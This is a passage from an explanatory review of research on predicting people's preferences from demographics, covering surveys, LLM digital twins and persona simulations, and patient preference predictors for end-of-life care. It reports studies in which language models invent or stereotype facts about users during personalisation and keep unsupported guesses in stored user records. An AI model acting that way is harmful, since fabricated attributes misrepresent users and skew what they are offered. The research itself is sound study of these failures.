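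The same model was much better at ranking countries. The median correlation between its predicted national averages and the real ones was −0.03 when it was given only a respondent's age, gender and birth year, and 0.52 when it was given only the country. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries did about as well, at 0.55. Predictions like these can therefore give a fair idea of whether Finns trust the police more than Bulgarians do, but they reveal almost nothing about which individual Finns trust the police.

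### A person's own answers compared with their profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with other ways of describing a person. They used datasets in which each participant had judged several items, such as questions in a US opinion poll, possible hate speech, or potentially toxic material. They trained a language model to predict these judgements under four conditions:

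- The model knew nothing about the person.
- It knew the person's demographic traits, of which the datasets recorded between 5 and 20.
- It saw some of the person's other judgements.
- It read a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another language model had written from those other judgements. One such profile included the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language".

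The researchers then tested the model on people who were not in its training data. A person's other judgements improved its predictions most, followed by value profiles, which kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgements. Demographics generally brought a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

The exception was the opinion poll, where demographics predicted answers well and value profiles did no better. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, which they counted as a demographic trait. As with the left-right scale, the result mostly means that political opinions predict other political opinions.

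Sample size may also have affected the results. The poll covered about 10,000 people, while the hate speech data came from 864 and the toxicity data from 160. The researchers set aside half of the participants for testing, so the model had only about 80 people to learn from about how age or race relates to judgements of toxicity. A larger toxicity dataset might reveal links that this one was too small to show.

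Another of their results suggests that sample size is not the whole explanation. They sorted participants into groups with similar value profiles and predicted each person's judgements from their group. For toxicity, two groups were enough to keep 60% of the useful information, and the main difference between them was how sensitive people were to offensive material in general. When they used four groups, each had nearly the same demographic make-up. The disagreement about toxicity was easy to describe, but demographic traits were little help in predicting which side a person was on. In the opinion poll, by contrast, the groups largely matched the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the sorting had not used political affiliation.

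A value profile can't be built without a record of some of the person's judgements. But where people can answer a few questions, their answers are likely to be more useful than a long list of demographic traits. *ExpertIVS* indicates how much demographics add once some of a person's values are known. When simulated respondents answered questions on a topic that their descriptions left out, their answers roughly matched the real person's 57.4% of the time if the description included demographics and 54.8% if it didn't. When the description covered the topic, demographics made almost no difference (90.8% with them, 90.5% without).

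### What households buy

Shopping records show how people spend their own money. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, analysed the groceries that 480 US households bought over 26 months between 1991 and 1993. Economists call preferences inferred from purchases "revealed preferences", and they test whether a single shopper with stable tastes could have made a given set of purchases. For instance, someone who chooses basket A when basket B is cheaper seems to prefer A, so a shopper with stable tastes would not choose B in another month when A is cheaper.

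Seror used this test to compare households. A computer picked one month's shopping from each household and grouped the households so that a single shopper could have made all the purchases in each group. It repeated this 500 times and counted how often each pair of households ended up in the same group. Two households' purchases alone passed the test 99% of the time. But when the purchases also had to fit with those of everyone else in the group, the average pair ended up together only 37% of the time. Some of that drop comes from the sorting method, since simulated shoppers with identical tastes often ended up in different groups.

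Seror then tested whether family size, income, age and education were related to which households ended up in the same group. Considered one at a time, family size, income and age were, but education was not. When Seror compared only households that matched on the other three traits, nearly all the links became too weak to distinguish from chance. The one exception was high income, and that link was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the twelve tests Seror ran.

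These traits can still help with prediction. Older people often live in smaller households, so age may add little once family size is known, and vice versa. A shop that knows only a customer's age can still use it to predict what groceries they buy. But the shop shouldn't conclude that older people have different tastes, because they may just be cooking for fewer people.

The test could also have missed real effects. In simulations with 100 shoppers, a simpler version detected a moderate link only 35.5% of the time. The grocery data cover more households, but matching on three traits splits them into 27 categories averaging about 18 households each. Seror's results are better evidence against large separate effects than against small ones.

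### Certain about the group, unsure about the person

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what 1,500 English-speaking online workers wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. A researcher read each answer and recorded which values it mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of answers, and no other request came up in more than a quarter. Gender, education and region were the traits most consistently linked to what people asked for. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for an AI that was kind, friendly or supportive. People with graduate or professional degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness.

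The gender difference is more than five times its standard error (how far such an estimate would typically stray by chance), so it is very unlikely to be a fluke. But it is little help in predicting what any one person asked for. Overall, 23% of respondents asked for a kind or friendly AI. If half of them were men and the rest women, about 29% of women and 17% of men asked for it. The best guess for anyone of either gender is that they didn't, so knowing someone's gender wouldn't change the guess. If we picked one woman and one man at random, they would give the same answer 64% of the time. In 24% of pairs only the woman would have asked for friendliness, and in 12% only the man. Gender accounts for about 2% of the variance in whether people asked for it.

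A very low p-value is strong evidence that two groups' averages differ, but it doesn't show that they differ by much. Surveying more people makes the estimate of each group's average more precise without making the group's members any more alike, so a large survey can detect differences that are nearly useless for prediction. Wang's data covered about 20,000 people, enough to detect a correlation of 0.02, which accounts for 0.04% of the variance.

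Small differences can still matter for decisions about a whole group. A company that expects 10,000 men and 10,000 women to use its chatbot could plan for about 1,250 more requests for friendliness from the women. But it would be a mistake to make the chatbot friendly to every woman and brusque with every man.

The estimates are less certain than their standard errors suggest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe this part of their work as exploratory, and they used the same answers to choose which traits to examine and to measure their effects, which tends to exaggerate differences. When a second researcher labelled a sample of the answers, the two sets of labels agreed only moderately. The labels are also broad. Among people who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted unpopular facts. Correctly predicting that a graduate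 wants a truthful AI would not show which of these she wants.

### Where demographics predict well

Some links are much stronger. In every US presidential election since 1964, more than four in five Black voters have chosen the Democrat. In recent elections, about four in five white evangelical Protestants have chosen the Republican. The country as a whole divides almost evenly between the parties, but anyone who knows that a voter belongs to one of these groups can guess their vote correctly about 80% of the time or more.

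Yet even a link this strong can account for little of the variation among all voters. Suppose 12% of voters are Black, and 85% of them vote for the Democrat, compared with 45% of everyone else. Knowing whether a voter is Black then accounts for only about 7% of the variance in votes, because the best guess for the other 88% of voters is right just 55% of the time. A group's members can therefore be easy to predict even when the overall figure is low. This could be true for some of the European questions too, despite the average of 4%.

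Voting may be unusually easy to predict from demographics because voters usually have two serious options, and parties and churches have spent decades persuading particular groups that one option represents them. Nobody has done the same for the tone of a chatbot or the choice between mediation and a hearing. Strong links between demographics and preferences can also weaken quickly. Hispanic voters favoured the Democrat by a wide margin in 2020 and by a much smaller one in 2024, so a model trained on the 2020 election would have overestimated their support for the Democrat in 2024.

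### Answers, choices and refusals

What people say they want may not match what they choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 conversations in which participants could pick between chatbot responses. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the option with the most mistakes, even though truthfulness was the most common request in the survey. Two cases are weak evidence, and these participants may have wanted the truth but missed the errors. Still, a model trained on their choices could learn to give them something they had not asked for.

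Participants' answers, which averaged about 40 words, also leave out some of what people value. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted, so some differences between groups might shrink or disappear if researchers asked everyone about each value directly.

Purchase data avoid some of these problems, but purchases depend on what people can afford as well as what they prefer. Seror's data also record purchases by household, so they don't show which member's preferences determined what was bought.

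All of these studies also miss people who never take part. Response rates in European surveys have been falling for about two decades. Wang weighted the answers to make the samples more representative, but weighting cannot fix data that are missing not at random. These gaps can distort both average preferences and the link between profile and preference. For example, if low earners with strong views on immigration refuse more often than other low earners, the true correlation between income and those views could be higher or lower than the measured one. The other samples were narrower still. Seror's households all shopped at four supermarkets in the Midwest, and the people who described their ideal AI were online workers who could do so in English.

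## Experiments that give language models a demographic profile

Language models can guess a person's answers without a purpose-built survey, and several research groups have compared these guesses with real people's answers.

### Close guesses and correct rankings

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people on a US online panel. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. Each twin was given the person's answers to 500 questions, which took people almost two and a half hours to complete. Fourteen of the questions were demographic, covering sex, age, race, education, income, religion, political party and similar facts. Most of the others measured personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

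The researchers then ran 19 further studies on the same people and their twins, on subjects such as online privacy, sharing news and choosing an employer. They registered 164 outcomes in advance so that they could not pick the favorable ones afterwards. They also repeated the exercise with less personal information to see how much it contributed.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
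| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's length. On a 7-point scale, a guess one point off scores 0.83. Because near misses score highly, random answers can reach 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75, about the same as the best twins.

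Correlation measures whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. (It is slightly above zero for the model given no information about the participants, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers changed with the wording.) Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people from similar backgrounds who rate how much they feel a lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. In the real data for this question, the full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

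Which measure matters depends on the decision. A charity choosing which supporters to telephone needs a ranking, but a doctor deciding for one patient needs that patient's actual answer. For the second purpose, 500 answers were barely more useful than 14 demographic facts, which were little better than no information at all. The rankings were also weak. If answers and guesses roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographics alone. The demographics-only correlation of 0.145 is somewhat below the 0.21 obtained from five facts in Wang's European data, where the statistical model could learn from other people's answers to the same questions.

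Researchers often report a twin's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, which can make a twin look much better than it is. Members of this panel scored 0.817 against their own earlier answers, on a different set of tasks. The twins reached 92% of that score, but the model given no information about the individuals reached 90%. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of answers to personality questionnaires, also concludes that a low average error does not by itself show that a model has captured an individual.

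Personal information sometimes helps more. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from interviews, which reached a relative accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, compared with 0.74 for demographics alone. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised the figure to 0.86. The interviews may have helped because they covered some of the same topics as the survey, an overlap that also helped the simulated respondents in *ExpertIVS*. Peng and colleagues point out that earlier twin studies relied on published surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training data. That could inflate every version's score, though it would not explain the differences between them.

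The language model only partly explains the low correlations in the Columbia study. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's responses to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, without any such responses, did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, which is an advantage when nobody has yet asked the question. The original twins used GPT-4.1, and replacing it with the newer GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results overall. The best version, GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, reached a correlation of 0.232.

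### Pulled towards the group

The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Predicting everyone's answer from their group's average would also reduce variation, even if the averages were exact, so studies need to test whether language models reduce it more than the information they are given requires.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and had seven language models answer 55 of its questions, first with no information about the person and then with a demographic profile that included age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. They scored "alignment" by correlating the model's answers with the person's and averaging the correlations across all 1,000 people.

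They then calculated a homogenisation rate. For each group, such as everyone with a given level of education, they found the median answer to every question. These medians form the group's centre, c. If h is a person's own list of answers and m is the model's list for that person, the model has pulled the person towards the group when

‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than their own answers are. If we replace the model's answers with those of another group member chosen at random, the rate is about 50%.

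Adding a demographic profile raised the alignment of GPT-5.1, the most advanced model Zhong and colleagues tested, from 0.584 to 0.613. With the profile, the model's homogenisation rate was 80.8%. They concluded that the model became more accurate by replacing individuals with a group prototype.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The profile contained nothing about the person's opinions, so the model couldn't tell how they differed from their group. The group average is the best guess from a profile alone, so a model that placed everyone there would predict about as well as possible, but its homogenisation rate would be close to 100%. Copying the answers of a random group member would lower the rate to the human figure of 50%, but would roughly double the model's expected squared error.

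The rate includes even guesses that move from the group's typical answer towards the person's own. Suppose that a group's median answer to a question is 5 out of 10 and that one member answers 8. A guess of 7 is only one point off, but it counts as a pull towards the group because it is closer to 5 than 8 is. Much of the 80.8% may therefore reflect information missing from the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a permutation test to check whether the pattern depended on real group membership. They shuffled people's group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the homogenisation rate each time. If the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, they concluded that the model was moving towards the particular groups in the profile rather than towards a general average. GPT-5.1 and four other models passed for all six attributes, which is good evidence that they used the profile, but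 a perfect demographic predictor would also pass.

Another of their results also suggests that a lower homogenisation rate is not necessarily better. Instead of a profile, they gave the models a conversation in which a simulated user with that profile asked for career or investment advice. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre, and its homogenisation rate fell to 32.4%, which the researchers describe as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But the answers did not move closer to the real person's. Alignment fell to 0.539 after career conversations and 0.574 after investment ones, both lower than with no information about the person. The simulated users were built from demographic profiles and had no access to the real people's survey answers.

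A better test is whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. Zhong and colleagues divided the distance between groups in the models' answers by the distance between the same groups in the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's groups are as far apart as the real ones. When given a profile, five of the seven models scored above 1, including Qwen2.5-72B at 1.46 and QwQ-32B at 1.77. GPT-5.1 scored 0.95, so it did not exaggerate group differences by this measure, despite having one of the highest homogenisation rates. Even a model with perfect information about each group would exaggerate the differences somewhat if it always chose the group's most likely answer, as the legal-aid office did.

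Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, come closer to separating a model's errors from the limits of its input. They matched 14,000 respondents in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, with simulated respondents that had the same attributes, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions. Profiles explained 19.2% of the variance in the real people's answers. By the law of total variance, the best possible predictions from those profiles would vary by that same amount. The variance that profiles produced in the models' answers equalled 61.7% of the human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini, about 3.2 and 2.4 times what the profiles justified.

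Those figures also limit how accurate predictions can be. If a profile explains 19.2% of the variance, no prediction based on it can have a correlation above 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with people's actual answers. The two models reached 0.28 and 0.26, about 60% of the maximum. The profiles included personal values as well as demographics, which is probably one reason they explained so much more than the 4% in Wang's analysis. Both models gave too much weight to values, which accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in real people's answers but more than half in Gemini's and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's.

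Peng and colleagues looked for stereotyping in a different way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full records differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins with only demographics, 0.175 from those of a model given no information about the person, and 0.252 from those of the real people. The researchers took this as a sign that the twins relied heavily on demographics and made little use of the rest of the record. However, the full record includes the same 14 demographic answers, so some resemblance is expected. People's answers also vary a lot in ways that nothing in the record predicts, so even an excellent twin's answers would differ from the real person's.

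In one of the project's studies, about fees and surcharges, liberal participants supported regulation more than conservatives did, but their twins' answers overstated that support. In another, almost every twin's answer gave high school as the father's highest level of education. Missing information does not justify such uniform answers if the aim is to represent a population.

### Which groups a profile helps

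A profile can improve predictions for one group while making them worse for another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, who had judged how polite an email was, how intimate a tweet was or how offensive a Reddit comment was. 23 language models then rated the same texts, with and without a demographic profile. These ratings are judgements rather than preferences, but what someone finds offensive presumably affects what they want a website to remove.

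The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings within each group, rather than with the group's average, because an average can hide disagreement. For example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on women's bodies on a scale from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed much more.

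The group-distance score is based on the "earth mover's distance". Imagine each set of ratings as heaps of earth at five points in a row. The distance is the amount of earth that has to move to turn one set of heaps into the other, multiplied by how far it travels. When all the earth starts at one end and has to finish at the other, the distance is 4, so the score is

s = 1 − distance / 4

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. For the comment above, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 0.91 against the men's ratings when its profile described a man. When the profile described a woman, it scored 0.67 against the women's ratings, because it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", the rating that only half the women gave.

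Without any profile, the models' ratings of offensiveness matched those of White and college-educated raters best, so the models are not neutral judges. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests as a chat assistant does, had an average gap of 0.047 between White and Black raters. This is equivalent to shifting almost a fifth of the model's probability one step further from Black raters' views. Base models, which lack this training, had a gap of 0.089. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

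Adding a profile did not correct this in the instruction-tuned models. It slightly improved the match with the answers of White raters, men, and people with college degrees or no more than a high-school education. It worsened the match for women, Asian raters, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters, whose score fell by 0.033. The drop was largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. For politeness, no minority group's score fell. Occhipinti and colleagues say that profiles helped majority groups and hurt minority ones, but the education results do not fully fit that description.

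The models' ratings seem to have exaggerated or misrepresented how each group would respond. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, and the Black profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than the average rater did, but the Asian profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

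A profile can also improve a model's score without reflecting how the group differs from other people. The models rated emails as less polite than people did, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the rating in the direction that the group actually differed from everyone else.

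The study tested 11 models in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and the comparison suggests that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect. In the base versions, adding a profile improved the match for every group. Even so, the tuned versions scored 0.077 higher on average than the base versions when neither had a profile. The size of the gaps is uncertain because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater. When the researchers kept a single random rating per group for each text, the gaps in the models' default answers shrank, but every tuned model still matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. The losses from adding a profile remained when the researchers resampled the raters.

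In the digital-twin study, Peng and colleagues also found that twins' accuracy over all outcomes was higher for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance. These differences remained even though the twins had all 500 answers.

The researchers suggest that the language model's training text may represent some of these groups better than others. The scoring could also contribute, because twins tend to give less extreme answers than people do, which may make them look more accurate for moderates. Some groups may also answer less consistently, making them harder for any method to predict. Comparing the accuracy of each group's twins with how reliably its members repeat their own answers would help to separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, a company that replaced its customer survey with twins like these would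 probably misjudge its poorer customers by more than its richer ones.

### Filling in the rest of the person

In all these experiments the researchers chose the questions. An assistant writing a letter or planning a trip has to work out which facts about the user it needs, and it may invent the ones it lacks. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 fictional users. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing the user's home.

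A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the results and put each into one of four categories:

- **Grounded** claims repeat something the user revealed.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further, such as guessing that someone who is watching anime at 4am may be a night owl.
- **Stereotyped** claims rely on what people associate with a group. One model inferred from the engineer's job that the apartment had a "modern and functional design".
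- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the three facts.

On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were stereotyped or fabricated, which the researchers call "over-inference". The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On average, 31.1% of claims were fabricated, with no obvious link to the user's group, and 10.5% were stereotyped. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

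Models made unsupported claims at a rate of 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. All 12 models showed a gap. The difference came mainly from stereotyped claims, which suggests that evidence against a stereotype discourages models from using it. But the rate was 43.9% for users with no particular relation to a stereotype, so models seem to rely on group associations unless a fact about the user conflicts with them.

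These rates count a stereotyped claim as over-inference even if it happens to be true, so they do not show how often the models were wrong. The judge also ignored anything that the request itself implied. An itinerary could be marked down for describing the user as planning a weekend trip, even though the user had asked for a weekend itinerary. Some tasks also practically require guessing. The rate was 27.0% for birthday gifts, which a model can base on the user's hobbies, and 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home, where the prompt asked what the model thought the home looked like.

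The models were much more accurate when the researchers asked them only to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences as incorrect. Asking a model to check its finished work was less reliable. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 48.7% of them that way. Kimi-K2.5 rated its own work more harshly than the judge did.

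Invented attributes could cause more trouble if an assistant stores them. In a small trial with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had each model update a record of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's record grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one user's record even after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The growth is unsurprising because the instructions told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the failure to correct this entry is surprising. A guess in such a record can look just like something the user said, so the system cannot detect that the user's actual preference is still missing.

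### Does a profile help on average?

The studies disagree about whether adding a demographic profile makes a language model's predictions better.

| Study and model | What the score measures | Effect of adding a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Distance from each person's answer | 0.734 to 0.746 |
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Ranking people on each question | 0.080 to 0.145 |
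| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Pattern of one person's answers across questions | 0.584 to 0.613 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | Same | 0.336 to 0.605 |
| Zhong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 0.599 to 0.550 |
| Occhipinti and colleagues, base models | Match with a group's spread of ratings | Up 0.014 on average |
| Occhipinti and colleagues, instruction-tuned models | Same | Near zero on average; five improved and five got worse |

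Some of the disagreement arises because the two correlations in the table measure different things. Peng and colleagues compared people on the same question, so a model that gives everyone identical answers gets no credit. Zhong and colleagues compared one person's answers to different questions. Because people agree about many things, a model can do well on that measure by predicting how people generally answer. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 when it gave the same answers for everyone. The two studies therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 understands individuals three times as well as the digital twins do.

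In the study of values, the models with the worst default answers gained the most from a profile. All five models that improved ended up between 0.605 and 0.617, barely above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5-7B achieved without a profile. A profile may have helped Llama-3.1-70B so much mainly by correcting poor general answers, much as it did for politeness ratings. If so, the gain of 0.269 is a poor measure of how well the model predicts differences between groups.

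Giving a model more detail about a person does not reliably solve the problem either. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) tested how well simulated respondents reproduced the differences between supporters of different political parties. Replacing a bare party label with a summary of the person reduced GPT-5.4's error from 26.1 to 23.7 but increased Qwen3.8's from 23.8 to 29.2. In such a case, a detailed record might still help to predict individuals while making the estimated difference between their groups less accurate.

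A demographic profile probably helps a capable model predict opinions slightly better, but it's much less clear that it helps with contested judgements such as offensiveness. An average improvement also doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular group, as the results for Black raters show. Before using profiles, a developer would need to measure their effect separately for each group, with the same kind of question and the same model as the product.

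### From questionnaires to assistants

Even careful survey tests leave out much of what an assistant does. They usually give the model a list of attributes and a fixed set of answers, whereas real users reveal who they are gradually. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that differences between groups changed depending on whether a model received a user's identity as a direct statement, a name or a chat history.

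The models make few unsupported inferences when asked to list what they can infer, but more when doing tasks, which is another reason for doubt. A developer who only asked a model what it could infer from a few facts might conclude that it almost never goes beyond the evidence. The same model could still fill a recommendation letter with achievements the user never mentioned.

Conversations with real people are better evidence, but only if researchers also know what those people want. Zhong and colleagues repeated part of their work with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models they tested gave answers further from the group's centre than they had when given a profile. But a model can move away from the group's centre and also away from the user. To tell whether the answers had become more accurate, the researchers would have needed the users' own answers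 to the same questions.

These experiments also do not show what happens after a bad guess. A user can correct a wrong restaurant suggestion in a sentence, but if an assistant leaves out a job advert because it has guessed that she would not be interested, she sees no error to correct. Both errors count equally in a prediction score. The score also does not reward asking the user a question, which is often the easiest way for an assistant to find out what someone wants.

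## Predicting treatment wishes for patients who cannot speak

Unlike a chatbot user, an unconscious patient cannot reject a bad guess or say what she wants. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* cites evidence that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key decision is due. A relative usually decides for them, so a predictor would have to improve on the relative's guess.

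### What relatives have to guess

In many countries, a relative who decides for a patient must use *substituted judgment*, rather than choose what she would want for herself or what she thinks is best. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if he could, and a moral claim that the right choice is the one he would have made. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* quotes a textbook version, in which the relative imagines that the patient "miraculously were to awaken for a few moments" and asks what he would choose.

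If the patient wrote an advance directive or told someone what he wanted, those instructions come first. If nobody knows anything about his wishes or values, the decision is based on his best interests. Substituted judgment applies in between, when relatives must infer his wishes from what they know of him.

Researchers test relatives by giving the same imaginary scenario to a person who can still decide and to the relative who would speak for them. In one scenario, a stroke has left the person in a coma and on a breathing machine, and the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The person says whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the relative separately predicts the answer. Shalowitz and colleagues drew on a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The relatives predicted correctly about 68% of the time.

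The usual remedies for surrogates' inaccuracy don't seem to help. Surrogates chosen by the patient predicted no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not make relatives more accurate. Doctors were less accurate than relatives. Real decisions are probably harder than imaginary ones because relatives are frightened and grieving. *Surrogate Perspectives* cites research in which a third of relatives who made decisions in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Some of this distress comes from not knowing what the patient wanted, so a good prediction might help a relative even when it doesn't change the decision.

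### A rule with no demographics in it

The predictor that Shalowitz and colleagues tested in 2007 was much simpler than the one they imagined. It used no personal characteristics and applied one rule to everyone. The rule predicted that patients would want treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule came from opinion research, including a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

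The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and relatives given the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Relatives therefore did no better than someone who knew nothing about the patient except the medical situation. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* mentions evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic data could be as accurate as relatives, but this comparison is not such evidence, because the rule used no demographic data.

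The comparison also left out scenarios that the opinion research did not cover. Shalowitz and colleagues suspected that the scenarios they kept were easier, which would explain why relatives were right 78% of the time on those and 68% overall. Many of them concerned a coma or the person's current health, where most people agree. A patient who would wake up paralysed but mentally clear is a harder case, and the rule simply predicts that he wants treatment.

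Two equally accurate methods can make very different mistakes. Suppose 100 patients are in a hopeless coma, of whom 75 would refuse treatment and 25 would want it. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is right about 75 patients and wrong about all 25 who wanted to be kept alive. If relatives are right three times out of four, whatever the patient wants, they are also right about 75 patients. But they continue treatment for about 19 of the 25 who wanted it and about 19 of the 75 who didn't. A patient with an unusual wish is much better off with the relatives, but accuracy scores alone would not show this.

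Demographic data could help a predictor find some of those 25 people. For example, if members of a particular church were much more likely to want treatment in a coma, a model that used patients' religion could predict differently for them. This is the argument for the fuller predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014, which would use a wide range of demographic traits.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler saw three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could simply discuss it, or doctors could treat it as a weak or a strong default. They would follow a weak default unless the relative objects, and a strong default unless there is a "compelling reason" to think it conflicts with the patient's values. If a patient's daughter knows the prediction is wrong, it does little harm in a discussion, but under a strong default she would have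 to give doctors a compelling reason not to follow it.

### The first working model

Starke and colleagues built the first working version, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, one used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a "personalized" one used richer information about the person's preferences.

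The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the models on four groups and predicted the answers of the fifth, repeating this until they had tested the models on every group. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

That is a real achievement, since a spouse presumably knows a great deal that is not in a survey file. But most people give the same answer to this question, so a method can do fairly well without knowing anything about them. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* analysed answers from 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over in the same survey programme. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for the 65.2% of them who wanted resuscitation. The best model scored 70.6%, which suggests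 a gain of about five percentage points over always guessing "yes", though the comparison is approximate because the two samples differ. The demographic model can't have gained more than that.

| Who or what made the guess | Question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, all 16 studies | Various treatments | 68% |
| Relatives, easier scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| The 2007 rule, same scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
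| Always "yes", older Swiss adults | Resuscitation | 65.2% |
| Best Swiss model | Resuscitation | 70.6% |

These figures are only comparable when the question is the same, so 78.5% for the 2007 rule and 70.6% for the Swiss model do not show that the rule is better.

A five-point gain can also involve serious new errors. Always guessing "yes" never denies resuscitation to someone who wants it. To be more accurate, a model has to predict that some patients would refuse, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it predicts refusal for 20 patients in every 100. To gain 5.4 points overall, it must be right about roughly 13 of them and wrong about 7. If doctors followed the predictions, 13 people would avoid resuscitation they didn't want, and 7 would go without resuscitation that might have saved their lives. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so someone still has to decide whether that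 is an improvement.

### Using the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed relying mainly on data about the individual. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who has been in a persistent vegetative state for months. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A demographic predictor might find that most young women of her background would not want it to. A personalised predictor, built by further training a language model on material such as S's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers, might indicate that she would.

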